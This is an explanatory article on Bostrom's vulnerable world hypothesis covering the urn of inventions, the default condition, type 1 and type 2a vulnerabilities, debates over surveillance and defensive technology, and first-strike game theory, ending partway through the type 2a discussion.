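# Bostrom's 2019 classification of civilizational vulnerabilities: types 0, 1, 2a and 2b

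## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventing destructive acts than it is today. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the claim its name and an exact wording in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. Bertrand Russell had raised the worry in the House of Lords in 1945, according to the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, but earlier writers had not defined it precisely. Bostrom's paper sorts the technologies that could make the claim true into four types, which all rest on the same few definitions.

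### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial. Gray balls, such as nuclear weapons, are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, most of them white, and Bostrom considers their total effect on people overwhelmingly good so far. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries.

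No invention has yet destroyed the civilization that made it, so in Bostrom's terms humanity has not drawn a black ball. Inventions have destroyed other civilizations, and European advances in ocean travel and warfare were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply for the same journal, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that luck is very hard to prove. That seems fair, because a civilization whose urn held no black balls would see the same history as a lucky one.

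The picture is worrying because a ball drawn from the urn cannot be put back. As Bostrom puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." A government that tried to suppress a dangerous discovery would face leaks, spies and scientists abroad who reach the same result independently. Even if civilization collapsed and people forgot the discovery, they would find it again once research resumed.

People also can't reliably tell the color of a ball beforehand. In *How civilization could destroy itself*, a 2019 interview at the TED conference, Bostrom pointed out that physicists could not have known whether a nuclear bomb would need rare or common materials before they had done the relevant work. Expertise in the older technology may not help. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew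 naval weapons well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Bostrom lists several limits of the urn metaphor. Real inventions give some clues to their effects, as if the balls had textures that went with their colors. The balls are also linked, so that drawing one pulls out others, and many people draw at once. Ćirković objects more fundamentally that random drawing suits a thought experiment but is a crude model of how technology develops. Engineers build each step on earlier ones that they can explain, so Ćirković thinks researchers could map the possible technologies and find the black balls before anyone draws them, but concedes that nobody is close to having such a map.

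### The hypothesis and the default condition

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The hypothesis applies only if technological development continues, and it describes what happens by default. A world that changed its institutions in time could therefore draw a black ball and survive. The capabilities it refers to may also come from several inventions together.

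The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three features.

One is limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. As evidence, Bostrom notes that rape and murder still happen in well-functioning states that try to stop them. A police force that caught every murderer afterwards would still fall short of this standard, because it would not have prevented the murders.

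The world also has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states or protecting what they share, such as the atmosphere, especially where vital national security interests are at stake. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a plain-language version of the argument, Bostrom and van der Merwe define effective global governance as a world order with a single decision-making entity. This could be a world government, a sufficiently dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation, and they take no position on which would be best.

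The remaining feature is diversity of motives. The world contains many actors, both people and states, with a wide and recognizably human range of aims. Many of them act substantially from self-interest, which for Bostrom includes comfort and convenience as well as money, power and status. A few belong to what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the actors who would do things that destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it themselves. They might act from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or mere curiosity, or as part of an extortion plot. Bostrom argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that some fraction of people would choose any given action, however immoral or self-defeating. Because the term describes what people would do with a destructive capability, it includes an extortionist whose plot goes wrong, even one who never wished for the end of civilization.

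Ćirković warns against treating the residual as a fixed list of people. Its membership changes, and it is more useful to ask which experiences put someone in it. Ćirković's answer is that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant share of its members. The main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the claim is better read as a proposal for research than as a finding.

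"Semi-anarchic" is easily confused with "anarchy" in international relations, which means the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's concept includes that absence but treats it as a matter of degree, and adds that even capable states cannot fully control individuals. Nielsen observes that the policing and governance features define a civilization mostly by what it lacks. Ćirković objects, more substantively, that all three features concern what people do with a technology once it exists, although invention is just as ungoverned. A world that steered its research wisely but kept its present police forces and treaties would still be in the default condition under Bostrom's definition.

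### What counts as devastation

How plausible the hypothesis is depends on what counts as "devastation". Bostrom defines it as any event at least as harmful as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is more than a billion people. The two figures are benchmarks of severity, so other kinds of disaster could also qualify, though Bostrom gives no rule for making the comparison.

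No disaster in modern history has come close to killing 15 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom says this threshold is more than double the combined toll of World War I, the 1918 influenza and World War II, each taken as a share of the population. World War I killed roughly 1 per cent of the people then alive, and World War II about 3 per cent. The influenza's toll is less certain. *The Spanish flu* (Our World in Data, 2020) collects estimates that work out at almost 1 per cent, 2.7 per cent or 5.4 per cent. Bostrom's comparison holds with the low or the middle estimate. With the highest, the three disasters add up to more than 9 per cent, and the threshold is only about one and a half times that.

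Past events have fallen further short of the economic threshold. Bostrom writes that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less during the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

Still, Bostrom sets the threshold well below human extinction for a practical reason. The paper is about whether staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, which might require drastic measures such as much more surveillance or a world government. A catastrophe short of extinction can be bad enough to outweigh those objections. Bostrom supposes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept a large increase if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. People who value living in a sovereign state might likewise prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

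Bostrom also mentions a stricter version, which replaces devastation with existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanent damage to its future potential. The stricter version implies the ordinary one, but not the reverse. A technology that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would make the world vulnerable only in the ordinary sense.

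Nielsen offers a "Friendly World Hypothesis" as a very rough converse of the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the extinguishing of civilization near-inevitable, even in the default condition. Because Nielsen writes of extinguishing civilization and Bostrom of devastating it, both hypotheses could be true of the same world. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two rather than a strict either-or.

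### How vulnerabilities open, close and stabilize

Bostrom uses "technology" in the broadest sense, to include machines, scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies and memes. Any of these could in principle be a black ball. The hypothesis does not cover natural hazards such as meteors, since they do not depend on human progress.

A vulnerability can be temporary or permanent. If someone discovered a very easy way to make nuclear weapons, the vulnerability would begin with that discovery. It would end when people could affordably keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when technology had regressed so far that nobody could still produce them. Regress might not be enough, because finished bombs could outlast the ability to build new ones. If no protection is possible and no regress occurs, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom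 told the TED audience that the urn may also hold "golden balls", inventions that protect against black ones, and that nobody knows what order the balls will come out in.

Closing a vulnerability is different from stabilizing the world against it. Stabilization, in Bostrom's sense, means leaving the default condition in such a way that the vulnerability does not lead to an actual catastrophe. The dangerous technology may still be there, but the world has changed around it. This is why a vulnerable world is not a doomed one. Bostrom names four possible routes:

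- restricting technological development;
- ensuring that there is no large population of actors with a wide and recognizably human range of motives;
- establishing extremely effective preventive policing;
- establishing effective global governance.

The last three each remove one feature of the default condition. Restricting development fits the definition of stabilization less well, because it would leave the default condition in place and instead prevent civilization from reaching the dangerous capabilities.

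### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but considers it unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

Chris Anderson, the head of TED, raised one argument for such confidence in his TED interview with Bostrom. He suggested that if huge nuclear reactions were easy to set off, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do on purpose but do not happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks. Nielsen makes the same point about arrangements of molecules. Billions of years of random mixing have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, but a designer who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. The long survival of life is therefore evidence against dangers that would have arisen naturally, but little evidence against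 others.

Nielsen also describes a planet whose inhabitants do not suspect that their world is vulnerable. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin inert coating, so fire is practically unknown. But someone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand. The magnesium would burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen that would keep the fire burning and spreading. Until the inhabitants had learned a good deal of chemistry, the danger would seem absurd to them, and their ignorance would be their main protection. The example shows that being unable to think of an equivalent danger on Earth is little reassurance, though it does not show that one exists.

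The claims about policy are also limited. Bostrom holds that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger preventive policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. The paper does not assess whether it outweighs the reasons against. Bostrom discusses the downsides only briefly, acknowledging that these capacities could shield despots from rebellion or leave the world with a single point of failure, and asks readers not to infer from the brevity that the objections are weak. The argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and the power to resolve international problems that would cause devastation if left unresolved.

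### The four types

Bostrom's types differ in how the devastation comes about. In a type 1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. In a type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors, typically states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. In a type 2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. In a type 0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who expect it to do more good than harm use it and accidentally devastate civilization.

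## Type 1: mass destruction within reach of small groups

Bostrom introduces type 1 vulnerabilities through "easy nukes", an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with common materials.

### The "easy nukes" scenario

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. This difficulty, along with treaties and other efforts against proliferation, has limited nuclear weapons to nine states. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had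 one.

The energy in a bomb is cheap. Nielsen calculates that electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost around 50,000 dollars, and that a large American thermonuclear bomb cost only about 8,000 dollars per kiloton. He recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, thought a crude bomb would be very simple to make for someone who already had the plutonium. The main obstacle is getting the material. Bostrom's story removes that obstacle by having Szilard discover that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way, are enough to make a bomb.

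Szilard first asks other physicists not to publish, as the real Szilard did. Few will agree without knowing why, and each person he tells is one more who knows the secret. Meanwhile, physics advances until any inventive science student could work out the method.

Szilard and Albert Einstein then persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban publicly without revealing the danger, so the ban faces fierce legal and political challenges. If it survives them, universities close their physics departments, and the unemployed physicists wonder why. Some of them work out the secret and tell colleagues, and an opponent of the ban may publish it in protest. Bostrom adds that when many people can each take an action independently, the chance that at least one of them does approaches certainty as their number grows.

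The remaining option is to control the materials, but no government could eliminate metal. It could ban glass production and seize batteries, but pieces of old glass would remain for decades and people would hide batteries before the police came. The political will for such measures would probably appear only after explosions in a few cities, and by then many more would follow. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

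### The definition and the trade-off

A type 1 technology must be so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation "extremely likely" in the default condition. A technology that might let a terrorist group destroy one city would not meet this definition. The attackers need not cooperate or even know of one another, because hundreds of people who each destroy a city for their own reasons can devastate a civilization.

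In a type 1 vulnerability, greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of production, and vice versa. Bostrom illustrates this with three cases. In the first, "very easy nukes", even an unskilled person can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which is definitely a type 1 vulnerability. In the second, "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. This might not qualify, because most cities would probably escape destruction, although a rich terrorist organization would become much more dangerous.

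In the "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five people again need a year of work, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release. Unlike the previous scenario, this one qualifies as a type 1 vulnerability, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. A type 1 vulnerability therefore exists if it is either extremely easy to do moderate harm, which can mean the loss of a city, or moderately easy to do extreme harm. Bostrom gives no formula for the cases in between.

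### How many attackers it would take

The following arithmetic is illustrative and is not Bostrom's. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the 15 per cent threshold is about 1.2 billion deaths. Suppose that one person in a million is willing to attack, or 8,200 people in total, and that each attacks at most once.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | Share of the 8,200 who must succeed |
|---|---|---|
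| 500,000 | about 2,500 | 30% |
| 1 million | about 1,200 | 15% |
| 10 million | about 120 | 1.5% |
| 100 million | 13 | 0.16% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 0.02% |

With city-killing devices, the result depends heavily on how many people are willing to use them. If one person in ten million were willing, there would be 820 attackers. Even if all of them succeeded, at half a million deaths per city they would kill 410 million people, or 5 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom speaks of "hundreds of individuals" who would each destroy at least one city. At the same death toll per city, several hundred attacks would fall well short of the threshold for deaths, but they might still cross the economic threshold, since survivors would flee the remaining cities. With a pathogen that can kill billions, one group is enough, so the exact number of willing people hardly matters.

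Bostrom is the source of the one-in-a-million figure for the share of people who would cause mass destruction if they could. He calls a higher share plausible but offers no data. Human motives are diverse enough that a large population is likely to contain some such people. But the law of large numbers, which Bostrom invokes, does not establish how likely any one person is to commit such an act, and the nuclear cases depend on that likelihood. Bostrom also expects the share to rise after the first attack, because everyone would then know that such an act was possible.

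When a single success is enough, the risk depends on the chance that nobody tries. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models this situation using the number of actors who hold a civilization-ending technology and the probability that each will trigger it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a million people can make the pathogen and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of releasing it. The probability that at least one does so is 63 per cent, and with three million capable people it is 95 per cent. The model also counts people who trigger the technology by accident, whereas Bostrom places accidents in type 0, which one can see as the limiting case of type 1 that needs no malicious actor.

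### Why a smaller residual helps so little

Bostrom expects little from reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction. Halving this apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent, mainly because nobody knows beforehand how destructive the technology will be.

Bostrom does not write out the calculation, but a simple version reproduces the figures. Devastation occurs if the size of the residual, R, is at least N, the number of willing attackers needed to cause it. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability for N evenly over orders of magnitude, so that N is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Halving R then changes the outcome only if N lies between half of R and R. This range spans log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, orders of magnitude, whatever the size of R. If N could lie anywhere within three orders of magnitude,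 the chance that it falls in this range is 0.3 divided by 3, or 10 per cent. With six orders of magnitude, the chance is 5 per cent.

In Bostrom's example, a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people is roughly as likely to allow a million deaths as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attacks needed to cause civilizational devastation therefore ranges from about 1,200 down to one, a spread of about three orders of magnitude.

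The 5 or 10 per cent are percentage points, and they equal the same share of the risk only if the present residual is large enough to cause devastation in almost every case. If it were large enough in only half the cases, a drop of ten points would remove a fifth of the risk. Halving the residual would still reduce the risk by much less than half, unless it were already barely large enough in the cases that require the smallest residual. The even spread is only a way of expressing ignorance, and better knowledge of the technology could change the result considerably.

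Motives matter more while a technology is new, because for the first few years perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could use it. Stricter screening of job applicants could then keep it from a destructive person. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already assess the staff who have access to them, and such controls have grown in importance since the anthrax letters of 2001. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in these controls. They are not coordinated globally, so a would-be attacker can look for a country with laxer rules. They also focus on samples of microorganisms, although information is increasingly the greater worry.

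### Evidence about attackers and their power

Bostrom mainly cites two organizations as evidence that such attackers exist. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom judges that both would probably have used these weapons.

This evidence best supports the bio-doom case, where a single determined team is enough. It gives much weaker support to the nuclear cases, because both organizations had money, leaders and many members, so their history is little evidence of how many people would destroy a city on their own. Seeking such weapons also does not show that a group wants civilization to end, although a group with narrower aims could still end it with a pathogen it could not control.

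Bostrom's example of such individuals is malicious hackers, who act from many of the motives expected in the apocalyptic residual. Some have shut down city services to extort money, and others seem to act from ideology or curiosity. Bostrom concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer, so the comparison shows the range of motives but not how common they are.

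In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that destructive power is spreading to small groups. Many people in the technology world were then warning that guns, germs, hacking and other means let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. One reader of the post objected that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay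 for its development.

These observations are good evidence against a steady rise in the power of small groups, but weaker evidence against type 1 vulnerabilities, because one discovery could break the trend. In the world of "easy nukes", nobody before 1933 could have predicted the danger from the trend in how much one person could destroy. Some forecasts, though uncertain, describe such a break. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, warns that very rapid technological progress could produce pathogens engineered to spread faster, resist treatment and lie dormant for longer.

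### Preventive policing and the Panopticon

Several familiar measures would help against some type 1 technologies, but Bostrom finds none that works in general. Censorship only delays independent discovery. Controlling materials fails when they are everywhere. The threat of punishment deters most people, but by definition some of the "apocalyptic residual" will act whatever the consequences to themselves. More targeted steps could reduce the danger in biology. For example, a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers need not own the machines. Bostrom thinks it may be prudent to start with such steps, but warns that they cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time.

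The general remedy is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Its feasibility depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether the police can tell them from innocent behavior. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of today's technology could plausibly handle a considerable share of type 1 vulnerabilities.

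Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate very intensive surveillance. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the recording and can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces, and both people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

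Bostrom writes that if the price of this surveillance fell to about 140 dollars per person per year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8.2 billion people, that is about 1.15 trillion dollars a year, so the claim holds if world GDP is above 115 trillion dollars, roughly its present size. But the 140 dollars, or 38 cents a day, would have to pay for the device, the data processing and the officers. Bostrom suggests that falling prices may soon make the system affordable, and that at this price lower spending on crime would plausibly more than repay the cost, but he does not estimate its current cost.

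How well such a system must work depends greatly on the weapon. In the illustration with 500,000 deaths per device, police who stopped three quarters of the 8,200 attackers would keep the death toll below the threshold, although about a billion people would still die. If one release of a pathogen is enough to cross the threshold, stopping 99.9 per cent of the attackers would be too few, because eight would still get through. With either weapon, a system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would flag 8.2 million innocent people. Bostrom supposes that after the ruin of a few great cities the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, which would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,200 plotters.

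Bostrom argues that if a single malicious act anywhere could start a pandemic that kills billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused out of respect for privacy. Preventing such a pandemic would therefore require global governance as well.

A laboratory might publish a result, and within days a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. A surveillance system would take years to build, so it would have to exist before then. Bostrom considers building one and keeping most of it switched off, but admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government would only have to turn on.

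### The case for defensive technology

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written for a contest for criticism of effective altruism, proposes technological antidotes as an alternative to surveillance. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered pathogen, and stronger buildings and more scattered settlement could reduce the damage from easily made nuclear weapons. The essay argues that wide and fast progress makes the world safer, assuming that every black ball has at least one antidote in the urn. An antidote is more likely to arrive together with its black ball when many researchers draw at once, and faster progress shortens the wait if it arrives later.

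Drawing many balls at once helps only slightly in the essay's model. Suppose an urn of 1,000 balls contains one black ball and one antidote. If people draw the balls one at a time in random order, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw two at a time, the chance that the antidote arrives no later than the black ball rises only to 50.05 per cent. With a hundred at a time, it is about 55 per cent. Working faster helps more, provided that attackers do not speed up equally and that people can produce and distribute an antidote, such as a vaccine, quickly.

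Bostrom also favors defensive technology. He calls his approach differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He disagrees with the essay about whether defense always wins in the end, and neither side has evidence that settles the question. The essay assumes that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe. Bostrom allows that for some weapons the attacker may keep the advantage even then, in which case faster progress would only bring the danger sooner.

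According to the essay, governments probably can't steer technology well. For example, a ban on laser enrichment of uranium would restrict companies that want to fuel power stations, but states such as North Korea would ignore it. Regulation could therefore slow peaceful uses more than military ones.

A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that the essay misses Bostrom's point. A type 1 technology devastates civilization by default, so calling something type 1 already assumes that protective equipment will not save us. The author answered that surveillance is necessary only if the definition trivially makes it so. Both have a point. If vaccines would arrive in time without any change in the world order, the pathogen was never a type 1 vulnerability. The case for antidotes is therefore best understood as a reason to expect such vulnerabilities to be rare or brief.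 It does not help with one that already exists and has no antidote in sight.

Even a good antidote may have no one willing to pay for it. Nielsen notes that safety is often a public good, one that benefits people whether or not they pay, and that markets supply too little of it. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has called for markets to favor defensive technology, but in Nielsen's view neither Buterin nor Bostrom has explained how to make that happen.

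### Objections to the surveillance state

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. To prevent attacks for centuries, it would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress inventions that might strengthen its rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. The essay notes that states and empires have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's.

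These cases show what governments can do, but not how often a government with the Panopticon would do it. The essay's stronger criticism is that Bostrom too readily assumes that a state able to prevent disasters would be willing to do so. Many existing states subsidize pollution even though they have the power to tax it. At its most moderate, the essay accepts more oversight of nuclear weapons, AI and bioweapons, which is close to the partial measures that Bostrom suggests starting with.

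Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, question whether the surveillance would work. They find little to no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a threat to justify emergency powers and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and its provisions still underpin much of American surveillance. Cremer and Kemp cite research that found more deaths in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The people who control surveillance (militaries, large technology firms and powerful states) are often the ones who create the most dangerous technologies.

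The evidence on terrorism is only loosely relevant to the Panopticon, which would monitor people's physical actions as well as whom they call. Still, given that evidence, anyone who expects near-perfect prevention bears the burden of proof. The remark about who creates the dangers raises a serious problem for the remedy as a whole. Bostrom partly concedes this, saying that stronger domestic surveillance could worsen conflict between states.

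Cremer and Kemp would rather prevent the development of dangerous technologies. They cite the 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that field. Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and ruinous, but supports limited ones, such as ending work on bioweapons. The weather convention is encouraging for technologies that only states can develop, but less so for a discovery that a student could repeat with common materials.

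There is also a dispute about what Bostrom recommends. Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", and the essay on Enlightenment values calls it a one-size-fits-all antidote. Both descriptions go further than the paper, which leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. But the paper appeared in a policy journal, under a list of policy implications stating that a general defense against this kind of black ball "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance. Cremer and Kemp reasonably expect some readers to take this as advice. In the book version of their paper (2024), they use the term "response risk" for the danger that such advice does humanity more harm than good.

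Hanson warns that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that policies designed around unlikely extremes tend to turn out badly. He adds that one can invent extreme scenarios against stronger governance as easily as for it, and he would look for its new dangers as carefully as Bostrom looks for its new benefits. Bostrom responds to such worries that the risk of tyranny may be lower if people build a system of stronger governance calmly, with safeguards, than if a frightened government builds one in a crisis. One safeguard would require several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate. Bostrom leaves open how likely this is to work in practice.

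Nielsen discusses the same problem under the name "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it protects ordinary liberties while it detects catastrophic threats. Most surveillance systems have operated with little outside oversight and no effective competition, so Nielsen expects many obvious improvements to be possible. Nielsen is also surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. But none of them has had to stop every one of several thousand determined attackers, and Nielsen does not yet offer a design for a system that could.

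## Type 2a: powerful actors with a reason to cause mass harm

Bostrom defines a type 2a vulnerability as a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, "face incentives to use that ability". The devastation does not require anyone from the apocalyptic residual. The actors are typically states, perhaps alongside a few especially powerful organizations. The harm may take the form of a risk, and in a note Bostrom extends the type to regimes that devastate their own populations.

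Incentives matter so much here because few actors have the necessary power. If only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear attack would choose to, the chance that at least one of today's nine nuclear states would do so is about nine in a million. The danger is far greater when circumstances give almost any leader a reason to attack, such as the wish to stop an enemy from attacking first.

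This definition is looser than that of type 1. It does not require devastation to be "extremely likely" or specify how strong the incentives must be. Read literally, it could cover the real Cold War, in which both superpowers could devastate civilization and each had some reason to strike first in a crisis. Bostrom's main example, "safe first strike", is a more dangerous version of the Cold War.

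### Second-strike capability and how to remove it

Nuclear strategists widely credit the relative stability of the later Cold War to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Both superpowers had a reasonably secure one by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans leaned much more toward a preemptive strike on Soviet nuclear forces in a crisis.

Submarines contributed most, because strategists believed no attacker could find and sink a whole fleet at once. This belief may have been wrong. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were, in port or at sea.

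The alternatives had drawbacks. For a time the United States kept some of its long-range nuclear bombers in the air continuously, so that an attack on their bases would miss them. This was very expensive and made accidental or unauthorized attacks more likely. Hardened silos could protect land-based missiles, and with enough silos some missiles would survive. But an arsenal that large would threaten the other side, because it might also be able to destroy that side's weapons in a surprise attack. Launchers that move by road are harder to hit than silos, but the Soviet Union didn't deploy them until 1985.

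Bostrom removes this protection by changing three technical facts. In his scenario, missile submarines are easy to track. Nuclear weapons are also more fragile, so one explosion destroys other weapons over a much wider area, which would make silos, and presumably mobile launchers, much less useful. Finally, missile launches are very hard to detect, which rules out launch on warning, the policy of firing back before the enemy's missiles land. Bombers already in the air might still survive, so the scenario also has to assume that neither side could keep enough of them flying.

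In this world, the side that strikes first suffers relatively little damage, and the other is destroyed. Bostrom concedes that the attacker would still suffer from fallout and a worldwide depression. It might also suffer from nuclear winter, a cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, but war planners of the time largely ignored that possibility. Leaders act on what they believe, so a first strike that only seemed safe would be just as tempting.

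### The first-strike game

A simple game illustrates the incentive to strike. Two states each decide whether to strike or wait. If both wait, neither loses anything. A state that strikes loses c, which includes any losses from retaliation. A state that waits while the other strikes loses a larger amount, L. The table gives one state's losses.

| | The other state waits | The other state strikes |
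|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | L |
| **Strike** | c | c |

If a state thinks the other will attack with probability p and would lose L if attacked, its expected loss from waiting is pL. If its loss from striking is c, it does better to strike when p is greater than c/L. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a defense think tank, derived an equivalent threshold and called it the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960).

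When states have secure second-strike forces, striking first is almost as bad as being the victim. If c is 0.9L, a state should strike only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. In the "safe first strike" scenario, c might be 0.05L, and then any probability above 5 per cent is enough. A state would then attack even if it were 94 per cent confident that its rival would not, although both states still prefer peace to every kind of war.

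In this simplified game, an attacker loses the same amount whether or not the other side also attacks. If each state instead loses half of L when both attack, the lower threshold rises from 5 to about 9 per cent, which is still dangerously low.

More weapons can lower the threshold. Ellsberg considers a plan to station unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to Soviet losses if the Soviet Union struck first. If the United States struck first, they would add greatly to Soviet losses. If, for illustration, c rose from 60 to 62 and L from 100 to 150, the Soviet threshold would fall from 60 to 41 per cent. The American threshold would also fall, because the missiles would make an American first strike more effective. Ellsberg preferred submarines, airborne bombers and hardened or mobile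 missiles, which could survive an attack without greatly improving the ability to launch one.

### How each side's fear raises the other's

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether fear alone could drive two rational opponents to war. The analysis became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the later edition (Schelling, 1980), the chapter opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he expects the other to shoot in self-defense.

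If both sides calculate coolly and know the basic risks, this fear does not build up gradually. Schelling defines a basic risk as the chance that a side attacks for some reason other than fear, such as irrationality or a mistake. In the game above, where the threshold is 5 per cent, neither side has a reason to strike if each has a basic risk of 4 per cent. If one side's basic risk is 6 per cent, the other strikes in self-defense, and the first, foreseeing this, strikes too. A small increase in the basic risk can therefore make war certain.

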